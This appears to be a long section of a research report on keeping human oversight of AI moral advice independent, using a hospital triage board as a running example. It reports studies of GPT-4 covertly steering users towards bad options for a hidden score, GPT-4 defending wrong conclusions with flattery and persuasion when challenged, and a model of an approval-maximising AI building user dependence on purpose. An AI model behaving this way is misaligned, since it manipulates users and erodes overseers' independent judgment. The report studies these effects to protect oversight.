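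Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, with a correlation of only 0.07. A hospital might therefore catch more mistakes by consulting a small model than a rival company's best one, but it would also get more false alarms. If its first adviser is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, a rival with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.56 would disagree with 40 of those mistakes and with 40 correct verdicts. A small model that is wrong 34% of the time, the average for these models, would disagree with 56 of the mistakes but also with 296 correct verdicts. A board that had to investigate every disagreement would soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

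Two studies of other non-moral tasks suggest that the overlap can be even greater. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so a lawyer who saw all 15 answers would nearly always have seen the right one, but without knowing which it was.

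Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation that resembles random assignment. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random to screen job applicants, and each interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interviews. With randomly chosen models, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure does not measure shared error alone. But the simulation shows that using many different models can still leave some people rejected by all of them. The hospital's equivalent would be a patient whom every member's adviser ranks last.

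### Whether the models agree on moral questions

Researchers can at least count how often models agree on moral questions. Machidon and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with each other on 91% of the study's 500 moral items, slightly more than the 88% among human annotators. The models also gave more similar reasons than people did. When explaining why an everyday action was wrong, two models cited principles that overlapped by 69% on average, compared with 42% for two people.

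Much of this agreement is harmless, because many of the items have an answer that most people accept. It matters more whether the models differ from most people on the same items. Each model differed from the human majority on about 11% of items. With only two possible verdicts per item, two models would have agreed about 80% of the time if their differences from the majority were independent. Agreement of 91% implies that two models both differed from the majority on roughly 7% of items, compared with 1.3% expected by chance, which is a correlation of about 0.56. The majority can be wrong, so these differences are not necessarily errors, but a board that consulted a second model would often not have learned that the first disagreed with most people.

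Models differ more when values conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve frontier models on more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values, and found that model families consistently differed in which values they put first. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which used a small sample, also found that companies' models give different weight to basic moral concerns. These results are encouraging for a hospital, because the cases that reach an ethics board usually involve conflicting values. However, the second study also found that each company's more capable models gave answers further from those of humans, so consulting a wider range of models may not add a wider range of human views.

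Some disagreements between models are only noise. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave models from four developers 2,939 everyday conflicts from Reddit. When asked the same question again, the models gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases. Retelling a conflict from another point of view, with the same facts, changed 24% of verdicts. Changing the format of the request had an even larger effect. Verdicts were least stable where nobody was clearly to blame.

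If the hospital gives its AI advisers different summaries or prompts, they may disagree because of the wording. The hospital should therefore give them all the same briefing and instructions, and ask them each question several times. A disagreement that persists is more likely to reflect a real difference between the models.

### Why different companies' models fail alike

According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI that writes and tests software, the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they are different kinds of model. Companies train on overlapping public text and test their models on the same benchmarks. They may also start from the same base model, or train a new model on an older one's outputs (*distillation*). The paper cites an experiment in which combining models made their failures less correlated, but reliability improved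 less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent.

Developers also use similar *preference training*, which teaches a model to give the kind of answers that people or other models rate highly. If the raters at different companies have similar tastes, the models will probably end up with similar values. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards shared mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. But in an experiment in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a brief round of preference training lowered the error correlation of three small models from 0.17 to 0.15. The test was too small to rule out preference training as a cause of shared mistakes.

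Knight and Leveson's students made mistakes on difficult questions, but difficulty seems to explain little of the overlap between frontier models. When *Agreement Overstates Evidence* controlled for how hard each item was for the small models, the correlation between frontier models stayed at about 0.47 on general answers and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on safety.

Company policies may affect moral advice more than they affect these tasks. Developers face similar laws and similar risks of lawsuits and bad publicity, so they have similar reasons to make their models cautious about the same subjects. If every company's model declines to take sides on hard triage cases, as ChatGPT came to do on the trolley problem, the board will get the same response from each model but no judgment on the cases.

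### What people do with conflicting advice

Even a real disagreement helps only if people respond to it well. In the third of Wolff's four studies, 361 people considered two dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others and two everyday ones. For each dilemma, they read two short pieces of advice, one labelled as coming from an AI and the other from a person shown in a photograph. ChatGPT had written all the advice, and Wolff assigned the labels at random. The study shows how people handle advisers who conflict, though it did not compare two AI advisers.

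When both advisers recommended the same option, people chose it 61% to 68% of the time, depending on the dilemma. When the advisers disagreed, people followed each one 44% to 52% of the time, and the AI label made no detectable difference. People tended to follow the adviser they rated as more helpful. Wolff points out that people may have found the advice helpful because it matched what they already thought.

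The even split does not show whether the conflicting advice influenced anyone. Because the labels were random, people would have followed each source about half the time whether they ignored both advisers or chose the argument they preferred. They made the decision themselves if they ignored both, but if they chose the argument they liked, they may have used it as a respectable defence of what they already wanted.

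The hospital could look for this in its members' sealed confidence ratings. Reading good arguments on both sides would normally make a member less sure, so a member who becomes surer has probably counted only the adviser that agreed with them.

Conflicting advice did not lead many of Wolff's participants to withhold judgment either. About 5% of their answers to conflicting advice were exactly in the middle of the slider, compared with 3% when the advisers agreed. Undecided people may have missed the exact midpoint, but an institution should not rely on disagreement to make its overseers pause. It could require them to write down what the advisers disagree about before they decide. It should also show conflicting advice together, since most of the cadets who changed their judgment after one recommendation changed it again after an opposing one.

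The source of advice may matter more in other settings. In *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2025), 230 participants agreed less with moral judgments they thought a machine had made. The judgments came from people and from old GPT-3.5 models. If board members feel similarly about particular AI companies, they could dismiss an adviser because of who built it. The hospital could prevent this by hiding the models' names.

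### Costs and false confidence

Fees are probably the smallest burden, because a chatbot's second opinion is cheap compared with a second team of programmers. The members' time is a larger burden. If each adviser's argument takes five minutes to read, two extra advisers on 1,000 cases would take nine members a total of 1,500 hours. If members read a second model's argument only when it disagreed with the first, and it disagreed in 9% of cases, as in the example with a correlation of 0.5, the reading would take about 68 hours. The hospital would also have to check how each additional company handles patient records, and urgent cases may not leave time to compare advisers.

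Agreement between advisers could do more harm than conflict. In Wolff's studies, two advisers who agreed seemed to persuade people more than a single adviser did, although this compares separate experiments. If the advisers' errors are correlated, the second adviser deserves little of that extra trust. In the earlier example, the two advisers' agreement raised the chance of a right verdict from 90% to 94%, but a board that assumed independent errors would estimate that chance at almost 99%.

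*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the correlation instead of relying on company names, and measuring it again whenever a model changes. An ethics board has no answer key for measuring it, but Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute. The hospital could ask both models whether patient A should go before patient B, and separately whether B should go before A. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share a mistake, whichever patient should go first. On factual claims, this kind of check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers. It cannot detect when both models consistently favour the wrong patient, which is the mistake a board most needs to find.

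### Members are still exposed

An overseer who takes advice from a different developer's model is still exposed to AI influence. A hospital overseer who consults only a rival developer's model may keep the hospital's own AI from shaping their views, but the more errors the two systems share, the less useful those views are as a check on the hospital's AI.

In the running example, the hospital's AI is wrong in 20% of cases, and an unexposed member's agreement is worth a factor of 2.67. If a member follows the hospital's AI in 90% of cases, their agreement is worth a factor of only 1.05, and they object to 7% of the AI's wrong verdicts. Suppose the member instead follows a rival's model equally often, and that model is also wrong in 20% of cases. If the two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the factor rises to 1.56, and the member objects to 43% of the hospital AI's wrong verdicts.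 Switching advisers therefore recovers a good part of the value lost through deferral. If the errors were independent, the factor would be 3.8, higher than for an unexposed member.

Using models from different developers cannot correct a bias that all the models share. If every model is too quick to call behaviour acceptable, the models will push all nine members the same way even when they are assigned at random, and comparing notes will only reassure the members. The hospital could detect the bias only by asking people who do not take moral advice from any of these models.

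## Appointing people to argue against the AI's verdict

A board that has grown used to its AI may have no disagreements to report. Adversarial review, the fourth proposal, has people argue against a ranking whether or not they agree with it. This might work even with people who use AI every day, because someone can look for the weak point in a verdict they accept, as defence lawyers routinely do.

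### How a review would run

The hospital draws a random sample of the rankings its board has approved and gives each ranking to two or three reviewers who had no part in approving it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For a reviewer, these would mean the power to reopen a case, the full patient file, enough time and energy to do the job, and a wish to find mistakes. Some reviewers should come from a panel that has not been exposed to AI.

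Reviewers first read the original file and seal their own verdict. They then see the AI's ranking and argument as a fixed document, not a chat, and finally the board's reasons. Each reviewer writes a page that identifies the weakest step in the argument, says which patient the ranking wrongs and why, and states what would answer the objection. They also rate how strongly they believe the objection, from 0 to 100. Reviewers who find nothing serious may say so, but must list what they checked.

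People who did not raise the objections should judge them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a hiring example in which some staff check the AI's handling of individual applicants and others track its ratings of whole groups. Both report problems to a compliance team, which assesses whether they are fairness issues. The hospital could send each objection to three judges who neither wrote it nor approved the ranking. The judges would give written reasons, and the case would reopen if they upheld the objection.

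The hospital should pay reviewers for their time, because a fee per objection would encourage a lot of weak objections. A fee per upheld objection would not be much better, since reviewers would learn to write what the judges like. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth warns that people who openly dissent take a risk and don't gain anyone's respect for it (quoted in The Waiter's Pad, *Charlan Nemeth*, 2018). Reviewers therefore also need fixed terms, so that a manager they have annoyed cannot quietly drop them.

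### Assigned advocates and real dissenters

In 1587 the Catholic Church began appointing a *devil's advocate* to argue against each candidate for sainthood. It abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens to make the case against her. Hitchens had called her a fraud and believed what he argued, whereas a devil's advocate argues because the role requires it.

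Nemeth tells this history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) and describes two experiments on whether the difference matters. In the first, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should get for pain and suffering. The options ranged from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and everyone favoured less than $150,000. The other members' messages were scripted. In some groups, one of these members argued for a high sum, using identical arguments whether participants believed that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

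Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more defences of their original position. This is worrying for a hospital, because an adversarial review could leave a board more confident in a bad ranking than it was before. Few other results in this area concern something like a moral question.

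The second experiment, published as *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), used a management problem and eight rounds of discussion. The dissenter again followed a script, and was either a real dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, or one known to believe it. Participants produced more and better solutions with the real dissenter than with any of the devil's advocates. Even the advocate who believed the argument was less effective, apparently just because someone had asked them to argue it. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, since they can't change that person's mind.

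Experiments on business decisions offer more support for role-played dissent. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared groups of middle managers who worked on strategy using consensus, devil's advocacy, or dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also offers a rival plan. Both kinds of conflict led to better decisions than consensus did and made managers re-examine their assumptions more, with no difference between the two. Practice improved the decisions further and cut the time they took. But managers in the conflict groups accepted their group's decision less.

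Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, found the opposite on that last point. Students and managers were happier after structured conflict, but the study had only two to four groups for each method. In Roberto (2012), groups trying to solve a murder mystery did much better with a devil's advocate than without one. The finding most relevant to a board with an AI adviser comes from Valacich and Schwenk, who report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that in past research both methods beat relying on an expert whom nobody challenged. There is less evidence for *red teams*, groups whose job is to defeat a plan. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, finds some support from mock trials and war games but little general evidence that red teams improve group decisions.

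These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Nemeth compared role-played dissent with sincere dissent and kept the words the same, so the experiments isolate the effect of labeling dissent as role-play. The business studies mostly compared role-played dissent with no challenge, and the assigned critics could find real faults in a plan. An assigned critic is probably better than none, and a sincere critic is probably better than an assigned one. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, groups whose members really disagreed also looked for less one-sided information than groups with a devil's advocate. None of this research had people challenge an AI's moral verdict.

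The hospital can use the sealed verdicts to find sincere critics. If a member objected before seeing the AI's ranking, the hospital should ask that member to explain the objection as their own view, and avoid calling them a devil's advocate. It needs to assign critics only where nobody objected. Calling someone a devil's advocate doesn't seem to protect them from resentment. Clearer Moves' *Structured Dissent* argues that the role removes the social penalty for disagreeing, but according to Varol (2018), studies found that groups liked devil's advocates and real dissenters about equally.

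### Why reviews need a schedule

Randomly sampling the rankings a board approves can include errors that a hospital could miss if it reviewed only the rankings someone complains about. In the running example, the exposed board approves 970 rankings, of which 186 are wrong. A random sample of 150 of these would contain about 29 wrong ones, but if the hospital waited for the board to complain, it would review none of them.

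Liking an adviser may keep people from complaining about bad advice. In the experiment with covertly steering advisers, reported in the preprint *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a hidden score of 100 points for moving a user to one particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best. Users talked with it for at least ten turns about problems such as which fitness tracker to buy or what to do after a fight with a close friend.

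Nonalgorithmic gives the figures that PNAS published in September 2026. In the financial problems, 97.5% of users called a neutral adviser helpful, compared with 87% for the steering adviser and 79% for a steering adviser that also had a list of manipulation tactics. In the emotional problems, the figures were 87%, 86.5% and 76%. The preprint also counts the people who mentioned ulterior motives without being asked. Among users of the steering advisers, 13% to 29% did so in the financial problems but only 8% to 10% in the emotional ones, which are closer to moral questions. More people may have had suspicions they didn't mention, but a hospital that relies on complaints would miss those too.

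Telling people that a chatbot's provider has an interest in their choice may not reduce its influence. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points, and it was no less influential when people knew that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. Satisfaction surveys could even give higher scores to chatbots that distort judgment. PsyPost describes an experiment in which flattering chatbots distorted people's social judgments, yet people rated them as better and said they would return.

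Some people also notice a mistake and go along with it. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) ran four studies in which 1,445 crowd workers sorted simple images. The workers could do this perfectly on their own, but a substantial share followed the AI when it was plainly wrong, partly because they were uncomfortable disagreeing with it. In a 2023 conference version, which covered three studies, workers followed the AI's wrong recommendations in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks, more often than they followed identical recommendations from people.

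This seems at odds with the Russian experiment, in which people who had agreed aloud with an AI almost never wrote down a different answer. But Liel and Zalmanson attribute the pressure to agree with an AI to the legitimacy that workplaces give algorithms. A crowd worker may suspect that whoever supplied the AI wants its answers followed, and a hospital employee could easily think the same. A reviewer appointed to disagree with the AI has less reason to worry about this.

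Workers in these studies conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. The hospital should therefore tell reviewers what happens to the patient who doesn't get the bed, and let them know when an objection changes a ranking or a policy. The workers were sorting images, which is very different from triage, so this approach is worth testing in triage.

### Arguing with the model

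The obvious way to test an AI's verdict is to challenge the AI. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied this in "GenAI as a Power Persuader". Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes how 72 staff at Boston Consulting Group tried to check GPT-4's answers while deciding which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. Stackpole (2026) says the study had 244 consultants, so the 72 may be those who tried to check. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

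When consultants challenged GPT-4, it defended its original conclusion, even when that conclusion was wrong. It first offered more statistics. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the conclusion. If they still persisted, its replies came to resemble a sales pitch, combining claims to credibility, further logical argument and friendly "we" language.

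GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one may change its verdict more readily when challenged. That wouldn't make it more reliable, since a model that changes its verdict at every challenge will drop good verdicts too. Reviewers should instead check the AI's claims against the patient's records and the hospital's policy, outside the chat, as Kellogg's team advises. The team also recommends "judge agents", language models that criticise other models' output. These may well find errors, but a hospital that replaced its reviewers with them would have no human moral judgment.

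### Planting flawed verdicts

If reviewers object to very little, the rankings may be good or the reviewers may be poor. Programmers in the 1970s had the same problem with software testers, and some added known bugs to a program and counted how many the testers found. The hospital can do the same by planting flawed verdicts on closed cases, where no patient can be harmed. Reviewers should know that some verdicts are planted, but not which ones.

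Suppose the hospital plants 50 flaws. Its reviewers catch 30 of them, and also find 12 real flaws. They caught 60% of the planted flaws, so if they catch real ones at the same rate, the number of real flaws was about

12 ÷ (30/50) = 20,

and eight are still undiscovered. With numbers this small the estimate is rough, and anything from 12 to about 28 would be plausible.

A bigger source of error is the assumption that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. Real flaws are probably harder to find, because people can only plant flaws they can think of. If the reviewers caught only 30% of the real flaws, there were 40, and they missed 28. The estimate of eight missed flaws is therefore best read as a minimum.

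Medical journals have tested their reviewers by deliberately adding errors to papers, with poor results. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study that added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers found about three. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in studies of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some found none. Training reviewers may not help. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled trials with 616 reviewers and found no improvement, though results differed a lot between trials.

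More reviewers would help. If each independently catches 30% of flaws, three together catch about 66%. But reviewers with similar backgrounds tend to miss the same flaws, so the hospital should count what the three actually catch together rather than rely on this calculation.

The hospital can also use planted flaws to estimate the deferral rate. It can have half the reviewers rank the patients before they see the flawed verdict, and the other half afterwards. If 60% of the first group avoid the flaw but only 45% of the second group do, then about a quarter of the people who would have avoided it on their own followed the AI instead. But if the hospital plants so many flaws that reviewers suspect most cases are fake, they will think little depends on their answers, and Liel and Zalmanson's results suggest that they would then conform more.

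### Who decides what counts as a flaw

Research papers have published reporting guidelines, and *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes how researchers broke them to plant ten errors in each manuscript. Ethics has no universally accepted equivalent, but a hospital does have some rules of its own. If its triage policy forbids considering wealth, a verdict that favours the patient with better insurance is flawed by the hospital's own standard. So is a verdict that overlooks a patient's written refusal of intensive care, or one that treats two patients differently when only their names differ.

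A verdict that gives the bed to the younger of two patients is harder to classify, because some people think age should count and others think counting it is unjust. If the hospital planted this verdict as a "flaw", it would be grading reviewers on whether they shared the organiser's ethics. It could plant only verdicts that nearly everyone rejects when judging without AI advice, but then it would be treating consensus as truth, and the planted verdicts would be easy to spot.

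The people who choose the flaws should therefore be independent of the AI and of its developer, who might plant only mistakes that the system rarely makes. Before the review, they should write down which rule each planted verdict breaks. When reviewers object to something no rule covers, the hospital should record the objection as a moral disagreement and leave it out of the catch rate. This keeps the catch rate reliable but limits what it measures, because reviewers who are good at spotting broken rules may be bad at noticing that a rule is unjust.

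### Costs and failures

Reviewers of medical papers in one of the training trials took nearly two hours per paper. At 110 minutes a case, three reviewers would spend a combined 1,100 hours on 150 real rankings and 50 planted ones before the judges read anything, though simple cases would go faster.

Clever objections to correct verdicts could do more damage than the cost of the review. In the sample of 150 approved rankings, about 121 are right, and a capable critic can find something to say against most of them. Suppose every ranking draws an objection, and the judges uphold 60% of the objections to wrong rankings and 20% of those to right ones. If each upheld objection reversed a ranking, the review would correct 17 mistakes and create 24. It would correct more than it created only if the judges upheld fewer than about one in seven objections to right rankings. An upheld objection should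 therefore only reopen a case, and reviewers need permission to report that they found nothing. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* notes that medical reviewers also sometimes suggest inappropriate revisions.

The same paper cites evidence that reviewers' performance can decline with time. Tired reviewers may start to object by rote, filing the same two paragraphs about patient autonomy every month, which the judges reject each time. The board can still tell the public that it has heard the other side. A drop in the share of planted flaws that reviewers catch would reveal this problem, and shorter terms and smaller caseloads would help prevent it.

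A tired reviewer's easiest option is to have an AI write the objection. The objection may be excellent, but it shows only what a model can find wrong with a verdict, and if the same model gave the verdict, the hospital has asked the AI to check itself. Using AI to help with the wording is also risky. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes experiments with more than 2,500 people in which biased autocomplete shifted the writers' own attitudes. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* adds that the topics included the death penalty and that warning people beforehand did not prevent the shift.

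Reviewers could write in a supervised room, as a panel would. If they work from home, the hospital can ask the AI to criticise each planted verdict in advance, and include some planted flaws that it misses. A reviewer who catches the flaws the AI found, but hardly any of the others, is probably using the AI.

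## How long the independence lasts

A hospital may appoint a reviewer who has never used a chatbot, but a year later that reviewer may use one every day. Even someone who avoids AI can pick up its views from people who use it. A sealed verdict avoids both problems but can go out of date. These changes happen at different speeds, and preventing one may not prevent the others.

### How reliance builds up and fades

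Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who takes advice from an AI over many rounds. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This is the deferral rate from the hospital example, except that it now changes with use:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t)).

Here δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is how fast use builds new reliance. The η is multiplied by 1 − ε because someone who already follows the advice 90% of the time has little independence left to lose. Reliance levels off when growth equals fading, so that η(1 − ε) = δε. Solving for ε gives the long-run level:

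ε = η/(η + δ).

With η = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, reliance approaches 0.10/0.15, or 67%. Each round closes 15% of the remaining gap, so reliance gets halfway there in about four rounds. After the advice stops, reliance loses 5% of its current value each round and takes 13 or 14 rounds to halve.

With these numbers, a hospital board's reliance on AI advice would start at zero and pass 29% in the fourth round. In the earlier example, a larger board approves more of the AI's mistakes when reliance is above that level. After levelling off at 67%, reliance would take 17 rounds without advice to fall back below 29%.

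Nobody has measured η or δ for overseers, and the model doesn't specify how long a round is. People who give up AI for three months keep about half of their reliance if a round is a week, but only about 1% if it is a day.

Oberman mainly asks when an AI would build reliance on purpose. In the model, the AI earns the user's approval, and in each round it can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more dependent. The second option earns less approval now, but dependent users approve more readily later.

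In one worked example, a message that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 units when it is sent and raises it by 0.01 units in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round session, a message in the first round has 14 later rounds to raise approval, and the discounted gains total 0.097, which is less than the initial loss. In a 16-round session, they total 0.102. An AI that maximises approval therefore never builds dependence if the relationship resets every 15 rounds, but does if it resets every 16.

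The reset removes the AI's incentive, but a trusting user can still rely heavily on the AI within a session, and the reset does not reverse decisions already made. The model also assumes a reset returns the person's reliance to a fixed level. Deleting a chatbot's memory would not reset the reliance of a board member who has used it for a year, so the hospital's nearest equivalent is probably to replace members at fixed intervals.

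Oberman also proves that a single check at deployment cannot limit how much control people eventually lose, because the conversations change the quantity that the check measured. If the hospital measured its board's deferral rate in the first month, it would need to measure it again in the sixth. It could also set a limit that members cannot relax, such as a fixed share of cases on which nobody may consult an AI, although Oberman points out that the people who enforce such limits use AI too.

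The model covers only compliance. It leaves out changes in what a person values, people who use the advice to form a plan of their own, and the loss of unassisted skill. A member who has let an AI weigh cases for a year may stop following it and then judge worse than before, and neither resets nor limits on influence would prevent that. Members could also stop following the AI within weeks and still hold the views they got from it. The fading of AI influence after someone stops consulting it (*washout*) therefore involves more than a falling ε.

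### How long persuasion lasts

Several research teams have followed up with people some time after an AI changed their minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. AI models argued for positions on British politics in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) and in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, included a test in which a chatbot portrayed social media favourably. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) used an AI to make people more aware that they might be wrong. Teng and colleagues, whose chatbot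 nudged people's ratings of moral scenarios, asked for the ratings again two weeks later.

| What the AI changed | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Moral ratings | 2 weeks | All of it |
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | All of it |
| Attitudes to social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| British political opinions (2025 study) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Still present |
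| British political opinions (2026 study) | 5 to 10 months | About 15% |
| Willingness to donate to a charity | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

Only the first row is about moral judgments as such, and it comes from the smallest study, with 47 people at the follow-up. Ratings that the chatbot had pushed towards strictness rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale and were 4.7 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over time, but when they directly compared the ratings just after the chat with those at the follow-up, they found no significant difference.

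The study's design also leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. The chatbot argued for leniency when a first rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness when it was below. Extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer again. The average change in the control scenarios would not reveal this drift, because downward shifts from high ratings and upward shifts from low ones would cancel out. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a larger study that randomly assigned the direction of the chatbot's argument would resolve the doubt.

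The conspiracy study concerns factual beliefs. Its authors also found inconsistencies in how they had screened participants, Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. They released corrected data in September 2026, and they say a reanalysis supports the findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

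The political results suggest that shifts in opinion fade quickly at first and then slowly. If 40% of a shift survived each month, only 0.01% would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found about 15%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, though it suggests that a constant fading rate like Oberman's δ doesn't describe these shifts well. A few months without AI may remove most of a political shift, while the rest lasts much longer.

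All of these follow-ups came after one or a few conversations, but an overseer might consult an AI every day for years. Velez and colleagues come closest to testing ordinary use. In their study, 3,160 registered voters in three US states spent four weeks getting used to a custom chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

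The quiet persuasion moved attitudes toward basic income by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument about the policy moved a different group by 0.36, about ten times as much. Four in ten people assigned to the quiet persuasion never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage the topic. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing.

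This is reassuring about a board member who uses a chatbot to plan holidays, but less so about one who asks it who should get the last bed, because that member raises the subject and wants an argument. An institution that can't keep its overseers off chatbots should therefore at least keep them from discussing the kinds of cases they review with chatbots. A general moral slant could still matter more than a slant on one policy, since it could come up in far more everyday conversations.

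The hospital could measure washout by running the randomised abstention trial described earlier with groups that give up AI for two weeks, two months or six months. If the six-month group's verdicts differed from the two-month group's, two months would be too short. If the groups agreed, their views might already have recovered, or might not have started to recover.

### Influence through language and culture

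People who never use a chatbot may still pick up AI's influence from the news and from colleagues who do. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for this influence in unscripted speech, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation. The updated study covers 824,634 podcast episodes, the latest from April 2026. For each word that ChatGPT overuses, the team estimated how often speakers would have said it if ChatGPT had never appeared. They based the estimate on words that ChatGPT does not favour and that had followed the same trend before its release.

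Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more than expected. Their use of the word later fell to 15% below the expected level, after people had learned to recognise it as a chatbot's word and OpenAI's newer models had mostly stopped using it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected.

The team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". A few minutes later, the people described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment doesn't show whether the habit lasted until the next day.

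Later studies find similar patterns elsewhere, but the cause is less clear. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words favoured by GPT-4.1 have become more common in news writing, while matched words have not, though some journalists may have used AI to write. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in the use of such words in unscripted spoken English, but many were already becoming more common before ChatGPT.

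People can pick up words such as "meticulous" from AI without changing their views on moral questions such as triage, and there is much less evidence that AI's opinions spread in the same way. In the autocomplete experiments described earlier, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, the people whose attitudes shifted had just used the tool themselves. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) also studied direct users, and found that their messages to chatbots became less conceptually diverse after OpenAI released new GPT versions.

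In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), however, students who had been given AI access later wrote essays without it, and those essays were no more alike than other students' essays.

The case that AI also influences people who avoid it rests mostly on models of how influence spreads. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) considers an AI that edits the messages people send each other. A slight slant in the edits grows as people respond to one another's edited views. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network in which one well-connected source never changes its preferred word, and the word reached people who had no direct contact with that source. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is also a very well-connected source. Moral views may not spread as easily as words, since people have more reason to resist a moral view.

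Indirect exposure would be hard for the hospital to notice. Suppose AI has shifted its users' answers by ten percentage points, and people who avoid AI have picked up four of those points from the users. The unexposed panel would then differ from the users by only six points. As the AI's influence spread further through the culture, this gap would shrink, and the hospital might conclude that the influence was weakening.

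The hospital can guard against this mistake by giving the panel some of the same cases every year and comparing its answers with its earlier ones. If the panel and the users both drift towards the AI's verdicts, indirect exposure may be the cause. But public opinion changes for many other reasons, so the evidence would be stronger if both groups moved towards a view that was unusual before people began using AI.

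### The supply of unexposed people

The number of people who have never consulted an AI is also falling. If a share *a* of those remaining become exposed each year, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *a*)^*t*. At 20% a year, 33% are left after five years and 11% after ten. At that rate, a hospital that wanted 385 of its original panel members to be unexposed in five years would have to recruit about 1,175 now.

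The 20% is only an assumption. In the Pew survey described earlier, 5% of Americans who had never used a chatbot said they were very or extremely likely to start within a year. If 5% of the remaining non-users started each year, 77% of the original group would still be non-users after five years. But people can become exposed without planning to, for example when their employer or doctor adds an AI adviser to a service they already use.

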